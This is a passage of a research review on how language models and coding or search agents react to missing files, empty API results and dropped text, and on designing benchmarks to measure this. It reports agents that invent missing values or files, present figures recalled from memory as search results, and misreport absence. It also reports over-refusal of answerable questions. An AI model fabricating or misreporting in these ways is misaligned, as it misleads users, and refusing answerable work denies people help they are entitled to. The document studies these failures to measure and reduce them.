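If a model had an independent 0.1% chance of error on each document, its chance of making at least one error would be 10% with 110 documents, 31% with 369 and 47% with 637. The model would be equally good at comparing a question with each document, but it would have more opportunities to go wrong. The actual error rates of most models rise much less steeply, so their errors can't be independent. For example, a model that tends to confuse similar names might already do so with 110 documents.

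A stricter model, one that requires a closer match before answering, would fabricate less but would also reject some facts that are present, for instance when the question abbreviates a company's name. If strictness were the only difference between GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B, Air should have missed more of the facts that were present, but it didn't. Either Air is better at telling a true match from a near one, or Llama often detects that the match is poor and answers anyway. RIKER can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't present the same question in different formats, as PhantomFill does.

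The abilities to find facts and to reject absent ones are somewhat related, however. All seven models that fabricated less than 10% of the time at 32,000 tokens also got more than 91% of single-document questions right. The first ability may be necessary for the second, but it isn't enough, since Llama 4 Maverick got 97% of single-document questions right and fabricated 28% of the time.

Roig suggests that developers of the better models trained them specifically to resist fabrication. The changes between versions of the same size fit this explanation, as do OpenAI's results from rewarding GPT-5 for admitting that it couldn't complete a task. But RIKER doesn't report how the developers trained their models, so its results can't show what made the difference.

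### Size and length when the user asks what is missing

AbsenceBench asks models directly for the missing lines. GPT-4.1 outscored the smaller GPT-4.1 mini in all three of its domains, by about 14 points on average. In FaithQA, GPT-4o didn't flag gaps more often than GPT-4o mini. Together, these results might mean that size improves detection more than reporting, though the two benchmarks tested different models on different tasks. Across model series, the larger model didn't always score higher on AbsenceBench. Among Alibaba's reasoning models, QwQ-32B averaged 40.5% and Qwen3 235B only 23.1%.

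Fu and colleagues also examined length, using the documents in which they had varied the share of deleted lines. For each of three models, they fitted a straight line through the scores plotted against context length and calculated R², the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 would mean that length predicts the score exactly, and 0 that a straight line through length predicts nothing. The averages were:

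- 0.55 for poems
- 0.19 for number sequences
- 0.08 for pull requests

On poems, scores fell as the text got longer. Fu and colleagues note that this happened even below 5,000 tokens, whereas they say length affects models in the needle-in-a-haystack test only above about 100,000 tokens. On sequences and pull requests, the relationship between length and score was weak or unclear.

That doesn't necessarily mean length matters less in code. The poems were about three times as long on average as the documents in the other two domains, and their lengths varied more. A narrow range of lengths tends to give a low R² even if each extra line lowers scores by the same amount. Pull requests were also hard at any length, so their scores had less room to fall.

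The fall in scores on longer poems is weak evidence about how length affects whether a model flags a missing article. A longer poem has more lines to compare and, on average, more missing lines to copy out, and models make more mistakes when they copy long texts. A user who leaves out one of three articles isn't asking the model to copy anything.

### Size when the answer format applies pressure

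Of these tests, only PhantomFill compares models of different sizes in several answer formats. On the social media posts, the middle-sized Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, fabricated more than both the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.8 in all three formats.

Usman concludes that resistance to fabrication comes from training and that parameter count doesn't predict it. The claim about training is plausible, but testing three models isn't enough to establish the claim about parameter count. Anthropic hasn't published the models' sizes, and the models come from different releases, so their training differs too.

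The results from the small open-weight models don't show whether size affects fabrication. With required fields, all nine models fabricated in every trial, so that format couldn't reveal a difference by size. The two versions of Google's Gemma 4 differed in the other formats, but in opposite directions. The smaller e4B fabricated less than the 26B model in prose, but more when the form had an escape value. A test with only one of these two formats would have given a clear answer about size, but the answer would have depended on which format was used.

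### Whole documents missing from long inputs

No published experiment seems to have removed a whole document from a long input and measured how often the strongest current models flag the gap. FaithQA removed whole articles, but from short inputs and with older models, and AbsenceBench removed only single lines. RIKER tested inputs of up to 200,000 tokens, while some models now accept a million. It also tested only open-weight models available at the end of 2025 and left out GPT, Claude and Gemini.

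RIKER's results may not carry over to a missing attachment. Its questions are about a person and give no sign that a document should be there, so the model has to search the whole input before it can say that the person is absent. A request to compare three contracts states how many there should be. Even if each contract is 60,000 tokens long, the model only has to look for the beginnings of three documents, so length might make little difference. If a user instead sends 200 contracts and the application drops one, the model would have to check a list of 200 items against the input, a task much closer to AbsenceBench. The number of documents could then matter more than the number of tokens.

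## Missing files and empty search results in agents

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model requests an action, such as opening a file or running a search. A program called the harness carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then chooses its next step. An agent that can't find Article 3 can list the files in the folder or try another search term before it asks the user.

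An agent that fetches its own material can fail in new ways. It may take an empty search result as proof that nothing exists. If it invents something, it can save the invention as a file, which it will treat as real in later steps.

### Coding tasks with the required values removed

In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents tasks with eight parts. Each part involved several files that had to use the same random value, which was stored in its own file. They then removed some of these values by deleting the file or replacing its contents with filler of the same length. They also hid the tests from the agents because the tests contain the correct values.

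Each part had four tests, and agents failed almost exactly four more tests for each missing value. They passed about half of the 32 tests when half the values were missing, and none when all eight were missing. Guessing didn't help because the values were random. Agents that used many more tokens did no better.

The table shows how often each agent said it was blocked when all the values were missing.

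| Harness | Model | Trials in which it said it was blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Opus | 8 of 8 (100%) |
| Claude Code | Fable | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Claude Code | Sonnet | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Claude Code | Haiku | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5 | 0 of 8 (0%) |
| opencode | GLM-5.2 | 0 of 6 (0%) |
| All harnesses | All models | 17 of 46 (37%) |

Haiku wrote the missing file itself in three of its eight trials. GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 produced a confident but wrong result every time. Opus and GPT-5 both passed none of the tests, so they would get the same score if graded only on tests, even though Opus had told the user what was wrong. A log of the files an agent opens can also mislead, because an agent that writes a missing file and then opens it will appear to have read the file it needed.

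Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that the rate of reporting depends almost entirely on the model. The results for the four Claude models support this, since they all ran in the same harness. GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 each ran in a different one, so their rates of zero may partly reflect the harness, for example if its instructions discourage stopping. The samples are also small, so a model that reported the gap in all eight trials could have a true rate as low as 63%, and one that never did could have a rate as high as 37%. Haiku's low rate is more certain, because it reported being blocked in only 13.5% of a separate set of 96 trials.

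That result is surprising because in PhantomFill, Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in any of the 40 forms with required fields. A model's willingness to stop in one setting is evidently a poor guide to what it will do in another.

Working without a file can be reasonable if the model already knows the information it needs from the file. Mohammadi and colleagues also asked models to update code for Pydantic, a popular Python library, without access to any files. In 32 of 36 attempts, the code passed the same 53 of 79 tests. After the researchers renamed the library's functions and settings, 66 of 70 attempts passed only 24 of the tests. A model's memory can partly replace the documentation of a public library, but it can't supply a random value or a company's private settings.

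### When an empty result means nothing

An agent that tries to open a deleted file normally gets an error message, but a failed search may look like a successful one. Agents often get their data through an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent these four requests to a commercial service for finding people by job and company size:

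| Seniority | Number of employees | People found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | not specified | 160,884 |

The service requires "vp" for vice presidents and a comma between the lowest and highest number of employees. It didn't recognise "vice_president" and returned nothing. When the range had a hyphen instead of a comma, the service ignored it and returned people from companies of every size. All four replies had a success code and no error message.

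How much an agent can learn from an empty result depends on how often the service misunderstands it. Suppose matching records exist with probability p, and the service wrongly returns nothing with probability m when they do. After an empty result, the probability that there really are no records is

(1 − p) ÷ ((1 − p) + p × m).

If p is 90% and m is 1%, this probability is 92%, so the agent can be fairly confident. If m is 30%, it falls to 27%. If m is 100%, it is 10%, the same as before the search, so the agent has learned nothing from the empty result.

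One filter in the study came close to that extreme. It accepted at least 17 department names, but its description gave only "executive" as an example. All 88 requests across twelve models used a name the service didn't accept.

Li and colleagues then let the models see the results, search again and answer the user. Of 192 runs, 94 ended on a result with zero rows. In 11 of those, the agent had tried a different value without finding any records. Agents looking for information security staff tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the accepted term was "it". One agent dropped the department filter and got 42.6 million records.

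In 41% of the runs that ended with zero rows, the agent wrongly told the user that there were no such people, and in 28% it did so without hedging. In 12%, it invented a figure. One model answered from memory that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies, without saying that the search had found nothing. The models didn't claim that there were no records when a search returned some, so they weren't giving false negatives regardless of the search result.

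Most of the answers contained some hedge. A hedge is better than an unqualified "0", which one model gave several times, but the user still has to work out what went wrong with even less information than the agent had.

These percentages don't show how often agents mislead users in ordinary work. Li and colleagues deliberately chose filters whose accepted values were not all published, and a language model classified the answers. Services from two other companies produced no false empty results. One of them used standard language codes such as "en", which every model guessed correctly. The researchers are affiliated with Monid, the company whose platform they used to reach the services.

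The conditions for the failure are common. Among 2,501 public API descriptions, 40% state at least one rule only in prose, where software can't check it. In tests that sent altered values to live services, 44 of the 61 values that broke a prose rule failed silently, compared with none of the 111 that broke a rule software could check. Adding the accepted departments to the filter's schema as a fixed list cut the failures from 88 out of 88 to 0 out of 89.

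If no such list is available, Li and colleagues suggest repeating the search without the filter. This shows whether the rest of the request works, but not whether the service processed the filter correctly, since records would come back either way. Searching with an obviously meaningless filter value would be more informative. If that search also returns zero records and no error, the first empty result is poor evidence that no matching records exist.

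### Searches that answer a different question

A search can also return plausible records that don't fit the request. Li and colleagues asked models to find certified pre-owned cars through a service that described its filter as "Vehicle condition: used or new." The models set the filter to "used" in all 23 requests, so the service searched for used cars in general and returned 21. The service also accepted "cpo", the abbreviation for certified pre-owned, but the description left it out.

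If the agent presents the list as certified cars, it has rewritten the task. It had no way to find out about "cpo", but it had both the user's request and its own broader search, so it could have reported the difference. In the search for vice presidents, the service itself dropped the condition on company size, and the agent could have detected this only if the results gave the companies' sizes.

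### Values lost during a long task

An agent sometimes loses material it needs because the harness removes older input to make room. Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues studied this with 64-step tasks in *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026). In one task, each step added a new number to earlier results, but the agent could see only the latest four. Step 7 needed results 1 and 5, and result 1 was no longer visible.

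GPT-5.6 replied with only the number 3090. Claude Haiku 4.5 listed the results it still had, then also submitted 3090. Claude Opus 4.6 reported that result 1 wasn't available but continued with an invalid substitute.

GPT-5.6 and Haiku gave the same wrong number, so they probably handled the gap the same way, perhaps by leaving the missing value out of the sum. The answer alone therefore can't show whether a model noticed the gap. GPT-5.6 may have overlooked it or noticed it without mentioning it. Opus clearly noticed the gap, so its failure was in what it did next. These replies are examples, and Mehrotra and colleagues don't report how common each behaviour was.

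In tests with these settings, the agents also couldn't look up lost values and could only submit an answer, a constraint similar to the required fields in PhantomFill. Opus still mentioned the problem.

In a simpler task, agents had to recall stored four-digit numbers. They were right 11.3% of the time when the number was no longer visible and 100% of the time when it was restored. Showing them an irrelevant number of the same length instead lowered accuracy to 0%, presumably because they used that number. A random guess at a four-digit number would be right only once in 10,000 tries, so the models must have had some clue when the number was missing, although Mehrotra and colleagues attribute the 11.3% to lucky guesses.

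An agent's later steps build on its earlier answers, so one bad substitute for a missing value can make many later steps wrong. In one run of the addition task, 19 steps were wrong because a value was missing, and another 26 were wrong because they used an earlier wrong answer. The agent made no other arithmetic mistakes.

Agents don't always finish recovering lost values, even when they can. Mehrotra and colleagues ran 88 tests in which a model could rebuild a lost result by reading the earlier results it was based on. The model succeeded in 69, always with the fewest possible reads. In the other 19, it stopped before it had everything it needed.

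It is less clear how much such losses matter in real work. The researchers also examined logs from OpenHands, a coding agent whose harness shortens long outputs and marks the cut. In runs where the cut hid a line that the correct fix changes, agents that saw the line before their first edit solved 48.5% of tasks, compared with 35.8% for agents that didn't. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for task difficulty.

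### How agents handle missing details

When the missing item is something only the user knows, searching won't help. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, ran 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, with another language model playing the user. They sorted each agent's first response to missing information into five categories, which overlap with the possible responses to a missing article:

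- **Asks and waits:** requests the information before giving any answer that depends on it.
- **Proceeds and asks:** answers and requests the information at the same time.
- **Proceeds with flagged assumptions:** doesn't ask, but says what it has assumed or is unsure of.
- **Proceeds with unflagged assumptions:** doesn't ask, and treats a guess as fact.
- **Omits dependent content:** leaves out part of the answer without asking or explaining.

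Across 14 models, agents flagged their assumptions in an average of 35.5% of the cases where information was missing. Song and colleagues show the other four shares only in per-model graphs. The larger GPT and Claude models tended to flag their assumptions, while Qwen and Google's models often left them unstated.

Models need to be tested directly because their descriptions of their own behavior can be inaccurate. In a questionnaire, the same 14 models chose flagged assumptions as their typical response 62.1% of the time. The gap between answers and behavior was wider for requests that were impossible to meet in full. Every questionnaire answer was that the model would explain the conflict and offer an alternative, but the models did this in only 42.8% of such cases.

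Instructions may not change the habit much either. Song and colleagues told two versions of Gemma 4 to handle missing information in the way they normally used least. The rate of that response rose from 1.6% to 11.6% in the 31B model and stayed at 1.6% in the 12B model, but telling the 12B model to use plenty of decorative symbols raised their use from 3% to 97%. A plain request to state assumptions might work better, since the researchers always asked for the rarest response.

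Most of these gaps were personal details, where stating an assumption is often good enough, so the 35.5% can't be read as a rate for missing files.

### Text that a file reader drops

An agent may open the right file and still not receive all of it. Li (not the Li who led SilentProbe) tested programs that extract text from Office documents. Two popular ones for Word files, python-docx and unstructured, each dropped six kinds of visible content, including headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes. In a sample of 1,000 real Word files, 56% had text in a footer, 24% in a header, 13% in a footnote and 12% in a text box. These figures probably overstate how often something important is lost, because much of this text is likely to be page numbers and titles.

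One test document was a manual that gave the maximum safe pressure, 80 psi, in its footer. Li gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 the extracted text without the footer and asked for the maximum pressure. In all ten trials, all three models answered that the text did not state it. When the text included the limit, they always answered 80 psi.

"Not stated" correctly described the text they had received, and nothing in it showed that a footer was missing. The extraction program was at fault. It would still be safer to write "The text I received doesn't give a maximum pressure", as with a contract that was never loaded, because that would give an engineer a reason to open the file.

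An agent with access to the original file can sometimes find the missing content. Claude Code unpacked the document, looked at its parts, and found the limit in all ten trials. Codex, GitHub Copilot CLI and Google's Antigravity missed it every time.

### What a model can fairly be blamed for

A model can tell when it has made something up, so it is fair to blame Haiku for writing a file it had failed to find, and to blame the agent that presented a number of engineers from memory as a search result. It would be unfair to blame a model for not reporting a loss that left no trace in its input, or for not knowing a search term that nobody published.

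False negatives are harder to judge, because the agent may believe that nothing exists. Its background knowledge should lead it to doubt a search that finds no engineers at any US company, but an empty result for a rare job title at one small firm is plausible. The judgment also depends on how thoroughly the agent searched before declaring something absent, which a test called GroundEval checks. An agent that has tried only one term can still accurately report that a search for that term returned nothing.

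If a harness lets an agent submit only a number, its designer shares the blame when the agent makes one up. The coding agents could report a problem, since Opus used the same harness as Haiku and said in every trial that it was blocked.

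## Building a test and scoring the answers

A sound test also includes requests with nothing missing, to measure false alarms, where the model reports a gap even though it has everything it needs. FaithQA's missing-input tasks include no such requests.

### Requests that need every input

A tester should start with requests that nobody can fulfil if one input is missing. "How many bus companies did each article survey?" is a good choice because the answer needs a number from every article. "What do these three articles say about congestion charges?" is a poor one because a model can give a fair answer from two articles. The articles should be new or contain invented details, so that a model can't know the numbers from training.

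The missing content may also appear elsewhere in the input. If Article 1 quotes the survey from the missing Article 3, a model can repeat the quotation without inventing anything. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, had a similar problem using language models to turn answerable questions into unanswerable ones. When each question came with ten passages, missing information was the hardest of six kinds of flaw to create, probably because the other passages could still contain the answer. Anyone who removes an input to build a test should therefore search the rest for the same facts.

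The request should also ask *whether* Article 3 supports Article 1, not *how*, so that it doesn't assume the answer.

### Complete and incomplete versions

Each request needs a complete version and an incomplete one that differs only in the missing input. The complete versions show how often the model reports a gap when nothing is missing (the false-alarm rate) and whether it can do the task at all. If a model miscounts the bus companies when given all three articles, a wrong answer to the incomplete version may have nothing to do with the missing input.

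Muhamed and colleagues started one of their tests from 100 questions that all the leading models they evaluated had answered correctly. This makes it easier to attribute later failures to the flaw, but it leaves out harder questions, on which false alarms may be more common.

Removing an article also makes the request shorter. To separate the effect of length from the effect of the gap, a tester can use longer versions of the remaining articles in some of the incomplete requests. Each request should go in a new conversation, because a model that has just dealt with one gap may start checking for others.

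### What to vary

Models can react differently to gaps that look alike to the tester, so a test needs several versions of the gap.

| Feature | Versions | Reason to vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Input removed | Each input in turn | Most models in FaithQA flagged a missing response more often than a missing query |
| Position of the gap | First, middle, last | The order of the material may affect how easily a model can compare it with the request |
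| Label | Heading kept, heading removed | An empty heading gives the model something to notice |
| Total length | For example, 2,000, 30,000 and 200,000 tokens | Fabrication can rise in very long inputs |
| Answer format | Prose, form with an escape value, form with required fields | Some models report a gap in prose but make up a value in a form |

With three articles, these features give 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 162 combinations. At 100 replies each, that is 16,200 replies per model, before counting the complete versions. Picking a combination at random for each request requires fewer replies. Out of 600 incomplete requests, about 300 would keep the heading and 300 would lose it, and the other features would roughly balance out. That is enough to estimate the average effect of a heading, but not to study any one combination, which would come up only about four times.

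### Avoiding hints

The test instructions should never suggest that something may be missing, because a user who forgets an attachment gives no such warning. The exception is a test of detection alone, such as AbsenceBench.

Muhamed and colleagues warn the model that information may be missing, so their results show what models do after a warning. They instruct the model to answer only if the passages support a complete answer, and otherwise to reply with one of seven refusal codes. One code is for missing information and comes with an example.

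An escape value in a form, such as "not provided", also hints that some input may be missing. A tester studying forms should use the same form for the complete and incomplete versions, and report the results separately from those for prose.

### Sorting the replies

A grader can sort most replies to incomplete requests by answering four questions:

1. Does the reply tell the user that a needed input is absent?
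2. Does it attribute any content to that input?
3. If so, does it say that the content is hypothetical?
4. Does it attempt the user's task or a different one?

A reply that flags the gap gets a yes to question 1 and a no to question 2, whether it stops there or answers the rest of the request. Silent invention gets a yes to question 2 and a no to question 3, while declared invention gets a yes to both questions 2 and 3. The grader uses question 4 to identify task rewriting. For complete requests, the grader needs only question 1, and a yes is a false alarm.

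Recording all four answers is better than choosing a single category, because a reply can fit more than one. For example, a model might write two pages of invented comparison and mention in the last line that Article 3 was missing. A scorer who used only Question 1 would count that reply as a success.

At least two graders should sort some of the same replies, though their raw agreement can be misleading. Usman had a language model judge the prose answers in PhantomFill, and a second judge from a different model family agreed with it 93% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.61:

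kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

These figures imply chance agreement of about 82%. Most answers received the same label, so two judges could agree on most of them without reading carefully.

### Constraint Score

Hao and colleagues scored FaithQA automatically. GPT-4o first lists a request's intent constraints and sorts them into mandatory (m), important (i) and optional (o). It then decides whether the answer meets each one. The three kinds have weights of 3, 2 and 1, so the total weight is

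W_total = 3m + 2i + o.

The satisfied weight, W_met, is the same sum over only the constraints that the answer meets, and

Constraint Score = 10 × W_met ÷ W_total.

Suppose the request about three articles has four mandatory constraints and two important ones. Their total weight is 4 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 16. An answer that invents Article 3 and fails one constraint of each kind satisfies constraints with a total weight of 3 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 11, so it scores 6.9 out of 10.

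Hao and colleagues treat scores of 7 or less as signs of major intent hallucination, their worst band. This answer made up one of its three sources but only just falls into that band. If it had failed only the mandatory constraint, it would have scored 8.1.

The score also depends on how many constraints GPT-4o splits the request into. According to Hao and colleagues, a request typically has two to six mandatory constraints. If it has no other constraints, failing one of two gives a score of 5.0 and failing one of six gives 8.3, so the same invented article can look like a serious failure or a minor one.

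The formula can't score a correct reply, which asks for the missing article. GPT-4o should list no constraints when content is missing, so the total weight is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. But the published results include perfect scores on these tasks, so some replies must have received a 10 under a rule that isn't in the formula.

If GPT-4o overlooks the gap while grading, it could score a reply that invents the missing article above one that asks for it. It would list "explain how Article 3 supports Article 1" as a mandatory constraint, which only the first reply could satisfy. The grading instructions tell GPT-4o to check for missing content, which should make this less common, but Hao and colleagues don't measure how often it happens.

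A tester can avoid both problems by writing the constraints for incomplete requests by hand, since they know what is missing. Two constraints would be enough: the reply must say that Article 3 is missing and must not attribute anything to it.

The evidence that Constraint Score matches human judgement comes from 1,000 replies to complete requests for lists, stories and poems. Its mean squared error against human scores was 0.50, which means a typical error of about 0.7 points. When GPT-4o simply rated each reply from 1 to 10, the mean squared error was 4.72, or a typical error of about 2.2 points. But the comparison favours Constraint Score because the human graders also had to calculate a Constraint Score. It shows that GPT-4o can apply the method much as people do, but not that the method is the right one when an article is missing.

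### Scoring with a built-in answer key

RIKER and PhantomFill avoid most of these difficulties because the answers their inputs can support are known in advance. Code can therefore score the replies to RIKER's questions and PhantomFill's forms.

Usman also included controls in which the evidence was present. Some posts came with three replies that all took the same side, so a definite answer about the reaction was correct. A model that always used the escape value would have failed these controls.

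Because a program writes the documents, Roig can produce a new set for each round of testing that models can't have memorised. However, documents written from templates are more uniform than a company's real files, and Roig treats success on them as necessary but not sufficient for real use.

This kind of scoring works best with short answers. Code can recognize "14" as a definite number, but it can't easily detect when a long comparison changes the task without saying so. A tester could combine the two approaches by planting a random figure in each article, such as the number of people surveyed, and asking for all three figures along with the comparison. Code would check for a made-up figure, and human graders would sort the rest of the reply. Some requests should ask only for the comparison, because asking for a specific figure may make the gap easier to notice.

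### RefusalBench

RefusalBench is the broadest of these tests. Muhamed and colleagues wrote 176 instructions for adding a flaw to a question or its passages. The flaws come in six kinds and three strengths. At the lowest strength, a careful reader can still answer the question, so refusing is a mistake. The model should refuse at the other two.

They produced one set of 1,600 questions, each with a single Wikipedia passage, and another of 1,506 questions, each with ten passages, at most five of them relevant. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among nine leading models of mid-2025 on questions the models should have refused. A refusal counts only if the model also gives the right code.

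| Flaw | Example | One passage | Ten passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Who is the chief executive? The passage covers only the company's products. | 77–98% | 14–89% |
| Contradiction | What was the revenue? The passage gives both $10 million and $12 million. | 72–90% | 23–69% |
| False premise | Why did the Mars division fail? The company has no such division. | 32–74% | 31–78% |
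| Request for an opinion | Is this a good investment? The passage gives only the share price. | 23–74% | 6–42% |
| Ambiguity | How heavy is the bat? The passage mentions an animal and a baseball bat. | 18–47% | 10–76% |
| Wrong level of detail | What is the average salary? The passage gives 2 salaries out of 50. | 0–31% | 0–9% |

Across all six flaws, the best overall score was 73.0% with one passage, from Claude Sonnet 4, and 47.4% with ten, from DeepSeek-R1.

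Missing information was the easiest flaw to recognise in a single passage, but with ten passages, eight of the nine models scored about 30% or less on it. On average, the models answered 57% of these questions instead of refusing, compared with 12% with one passage. The instructions had warned them about missing information, so they might well do worse without a warning.

Requiring the right code makes some models look worse than they are. Amazon's Nova Pro scored 19% on missing information with ten passages, but it refused 90% of all the unanswerable questions in that set, often with the wrong code. Among single-passage questions with the wrong level of detail, models labelled 82% as missing information, which is a reasonable label when a passage leaves out 48 of 50 salaries. A refusal with the wrong reason is usually less of a problem for a user than a made-up answer.

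With ten passages, GPT-4o was the only model that did well on missing information, scoring 89%. It also refused 89% of the questions it could have answered, so it hardly distinguished between answerable and unanswerable questions. A test of only incomplete requests would have ranked it far ahead of the others.

This table shows the two kinds of error for six of the models, regardless of the code they gave.

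| Model | Refused answerable questions, one passage | Answered unanswerable questions, one passage | Refused answerable questions, ten passages | Answered unanswerable questions, ten passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 4% | 89% | 6% |
| Nova Pro | 29% | 14% | 80% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37% | 10% | 54% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32% | 11% | 26% | 47% |
| o4-mini | 18% | 22% | 33% | 48% |
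| Nova Premier | 29% | 16% | 21% | 54% |

Models that made fewer errors of one kind tended to make more of the other. With ten passages, none of the nine models had an error rate below 20% on both kinds.

The rates for answerable questions are probably higher than in ordinary use because each of those questions has a slight, deliberate flaw, such as the word "bank" in a question that is clearly about finance. The rates for unanswerable questions may also be too high. A partial answer that notes what the passages lack could count as an attempt to answer, although many users would prefer it to a refusal.

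Muhamed and colleagues conclude that neither size nor longer reasoning improves performance. Their evidence on reasoning comes from Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 73.0% without extra reasoning and 71.9% with up to 4,096 tokens of it, a difference well within the margin of error. The evidence on size is mixed. Llama 3.1 70B scored about three times as high as the 8B version, and OLMo 2 rose from 5% at 1 billion parameters to 19% at 32 billion, but Qwen 1.5 stayed below 17% at every size.

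They also argue that training can improve refusal. OLMo 2 models trained on preferences between answers did better than versions trained only to imitate examples, but by just 2.8 percentage points on average.

Their method for checking questions is worth copying. Four language models wrote the altered questions, and a question entered the test only if all four approved it. A human expert then accepted 93% of a sample from the single-passage set and 88% from the ten-passage set. One model's approval would not have been enough, because Nova Pro approved 98.5% of the ten-passage questions it had written, while the other three models approved only 55.5% of them.

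A model's stated confidence is no substitute for this kind of scoring. Muhamed and colleagues asked nine models how confident they were, and Claude Sonnet 4 was the best calibrated. But when it chose the top level, meaning at least 90% sure, it was right only 68.5% of the time.

### Claims of absence from agents

An agent can search before it reports that something is missing, so a test of agents should score the search as well as the answer. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) does this with questions about the records of a simulated company, such as whether anyone wrote a review after an incident. For each question, the answer key lists the places where the document should be. An agent that says the document doesn't exist gets full credit only if the log shows that it looked in those places.

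For these questions, the score is

(0.3 × answer + 0.7 × search) × (1 − v)²,

where v is the rate at which the agent broke rules about what it may access. An agent that correctly says "no" but gets nothing for its search scores at most 0.3.

In one case, an agent reported that nobody had created a certain page on a certain day. The page existed, and the agent had never opened it. The agent got 0 for the answer and 0.273 for the search, for a total of 0.19. Flynt showed the question and the agent's reply to two other language models, which rated the reply 0.90 and 0.85.

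The language-model judges saw neither the log nor the answer key, so that contrast is weaker evidence against them than it appears. An ordinary answer key alone would also have caught this mistake. The rule about searching matters most when an agent says "no" without searching and happens to be right.

Lucky guesses are a concern. On 39 questions of this type, DeepSeek V4 Pro's average answer score was 0.36 when it could search the records and 0.49 when it had no access to them. Documents were present in some cases and absent in others, so guessing worked about half the time. With so few questions, the difference could be chance, but you can't tell from the answer score alone whether an agent searched.

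Reporting the two parts separately is safer than combining them, because an agent that searches everywhere and still gets the answer wrong can get a combined score of 0.7, more than twice that of an agent that answers correctly without searching. The list of places the agent is expected to search also depends on the person who approves it. An agent that reads a complete index may know that a page doesn't exist without opening every document on the list.

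When a file is missing, the tester could count an answer of "not found" as supported only if the agent had listed the folder where the file was expected. Some of the complete versions should have the file in that folder under a slightly different name, to catch agents that give up too early.

### False alarms in ordinary use

A balanced test can hide how annoying a model would be in practice. Suppose the test has 100 incomplete requests and 100 complete ones. Model A flags 60 of the incomplete requests and 2 of the complete ones, while Model B flags 90 of the incomplete requests and 40 of the complete ones. Model A is right on 79% of all requests and Model B on 75%, so their scores look similar.

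In ordinary use, most requests are complete. If 5% of 1,000 requests lack an input, 50 are incomplete and 950 are complete, and the same rates give these results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps flagged, out of 50 | 30 | 45 |
| False alarms, out of 950 | 19 | 380 |
| Share of reports that are correct | 61% | 11% |

B catches 15 more gaps but raises 361 more false alarms, or about 24 for each extra gap. It is the better choice only if missing a gap does more than 24 times as much harm as a false alarm. That could be true for a system that checks prescriptions, but probably not for one that summarises news. B's users might also learn to ignore its reports, since nearly nine out of ten would be wrong.

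The tradeoff between A and B depends on the share of requests that are incomplete. If half of the 1,000 requests lacked an input, B would catch 150 more gaps than A and raise only 190 more false alarms. A company choosing between the two should estimate this share from its own records.

### How many requests to include

A measured rate is only an estimate of the true one. Usman reports the uncertainty as a 95% Wilson interval, which works well for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. If a model flags x of n requests, the interval is

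(x + z²/2) ÷ (n + z²) ± z ÷ (n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4), with z = 1.96.

A result of 60 out of 100 gives a range of roughly 50% to 69%. Each entry in FaithQA's breakdown by topic and missing part is based on only 15 samples, and a result of 3 out of 15 gives a range of roughly 7% to 45%.

The uncertainty matters most for false alarms. Model A raised 2 false alarms in 100 complete requests, which is compatible with a true rate between 0.6% and 7%, or 5 to 67 false alarms in 950 complete requests. With 20 in 1,000, the range would narrow to between 1.3% and 3.1%, or 12 to 29 false alarms. A test should therefore include many more complete requests than incomplete ones, even though the incomplete ones are its main subject.

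Muhamed and colleagues use a more cautious formula that holds whatever the true rate is. For one round of testing, the number of requests needed to come within ε of the true rate, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, is

n = ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²).

To estimate a rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, a tester would need 738 requests, though about 380 are usually enough in practice. The calculation assumes that the requests are independent and new to the model. If the model has trained on them, the test measures its memory, and adding requests only makes that measurement more precise.

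Requests built from the same articles aren't independent. A tester learns less about how a model handles new requests from ten requests in 60 versions each than from 600 separate ones, because one unusual article can affect 60 results. To allow for this, the tester can calculate a rate for each original request and base the confidence interval on how much those ten rates differ.

When two models answer the same requests, comparing them request by request gives more information than comparing their totals. Suppose one model flags 60 of 100 gaps and another flags 70. If the second flags every gap that the first does and 10 more, the difference is very unlikely to be chance, because equally good models that disagreed on 10 gaps would split them this unevenly only about once in 500 tests. If instead the first model flags 30 gaps that the second misses, and the second flags 40 that the first misses,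 the same difference in totals could easily be chance.

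## Checks that make a missing input visible

Remedies for missing input range from a few lines of code that run before the model receives the request to changes in the model's training. Some help a model detect a gap, and others make it more likely to report one. A clearer label under Article 3, for example, may not help a model that already detects the gap but invents the article anyway.

### Comparing a list of inputs with what arrived

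The program that assembles a model's input often has better information about gaps than the model does. It has a record of which files the user attached and can test whether the text extracted from each one is blank. This pseudocode uses that information:

```
needed  = ["Article 1", "Article 2", "Article 3"]
missing = []

for name in needed:
    text = received.get(name, "")
    if text is blank:
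        missing.append(name)
        text = "[MISSING: no text arrived for " + name + "]"
    add_to_input(name, text)

if missing and user_can_supply(missing):
    wait for the missing text, then start again
else:
    call_model()
```

The marker helps the model detect the gap, as markers did in AbsenceBench. Here, code can place the marker without knowing in advance where the gap is, because it can find an empty slot without comparing texts. The question to the user takes care of reporting the gap, because the user sees it regardless of what the model would have written.

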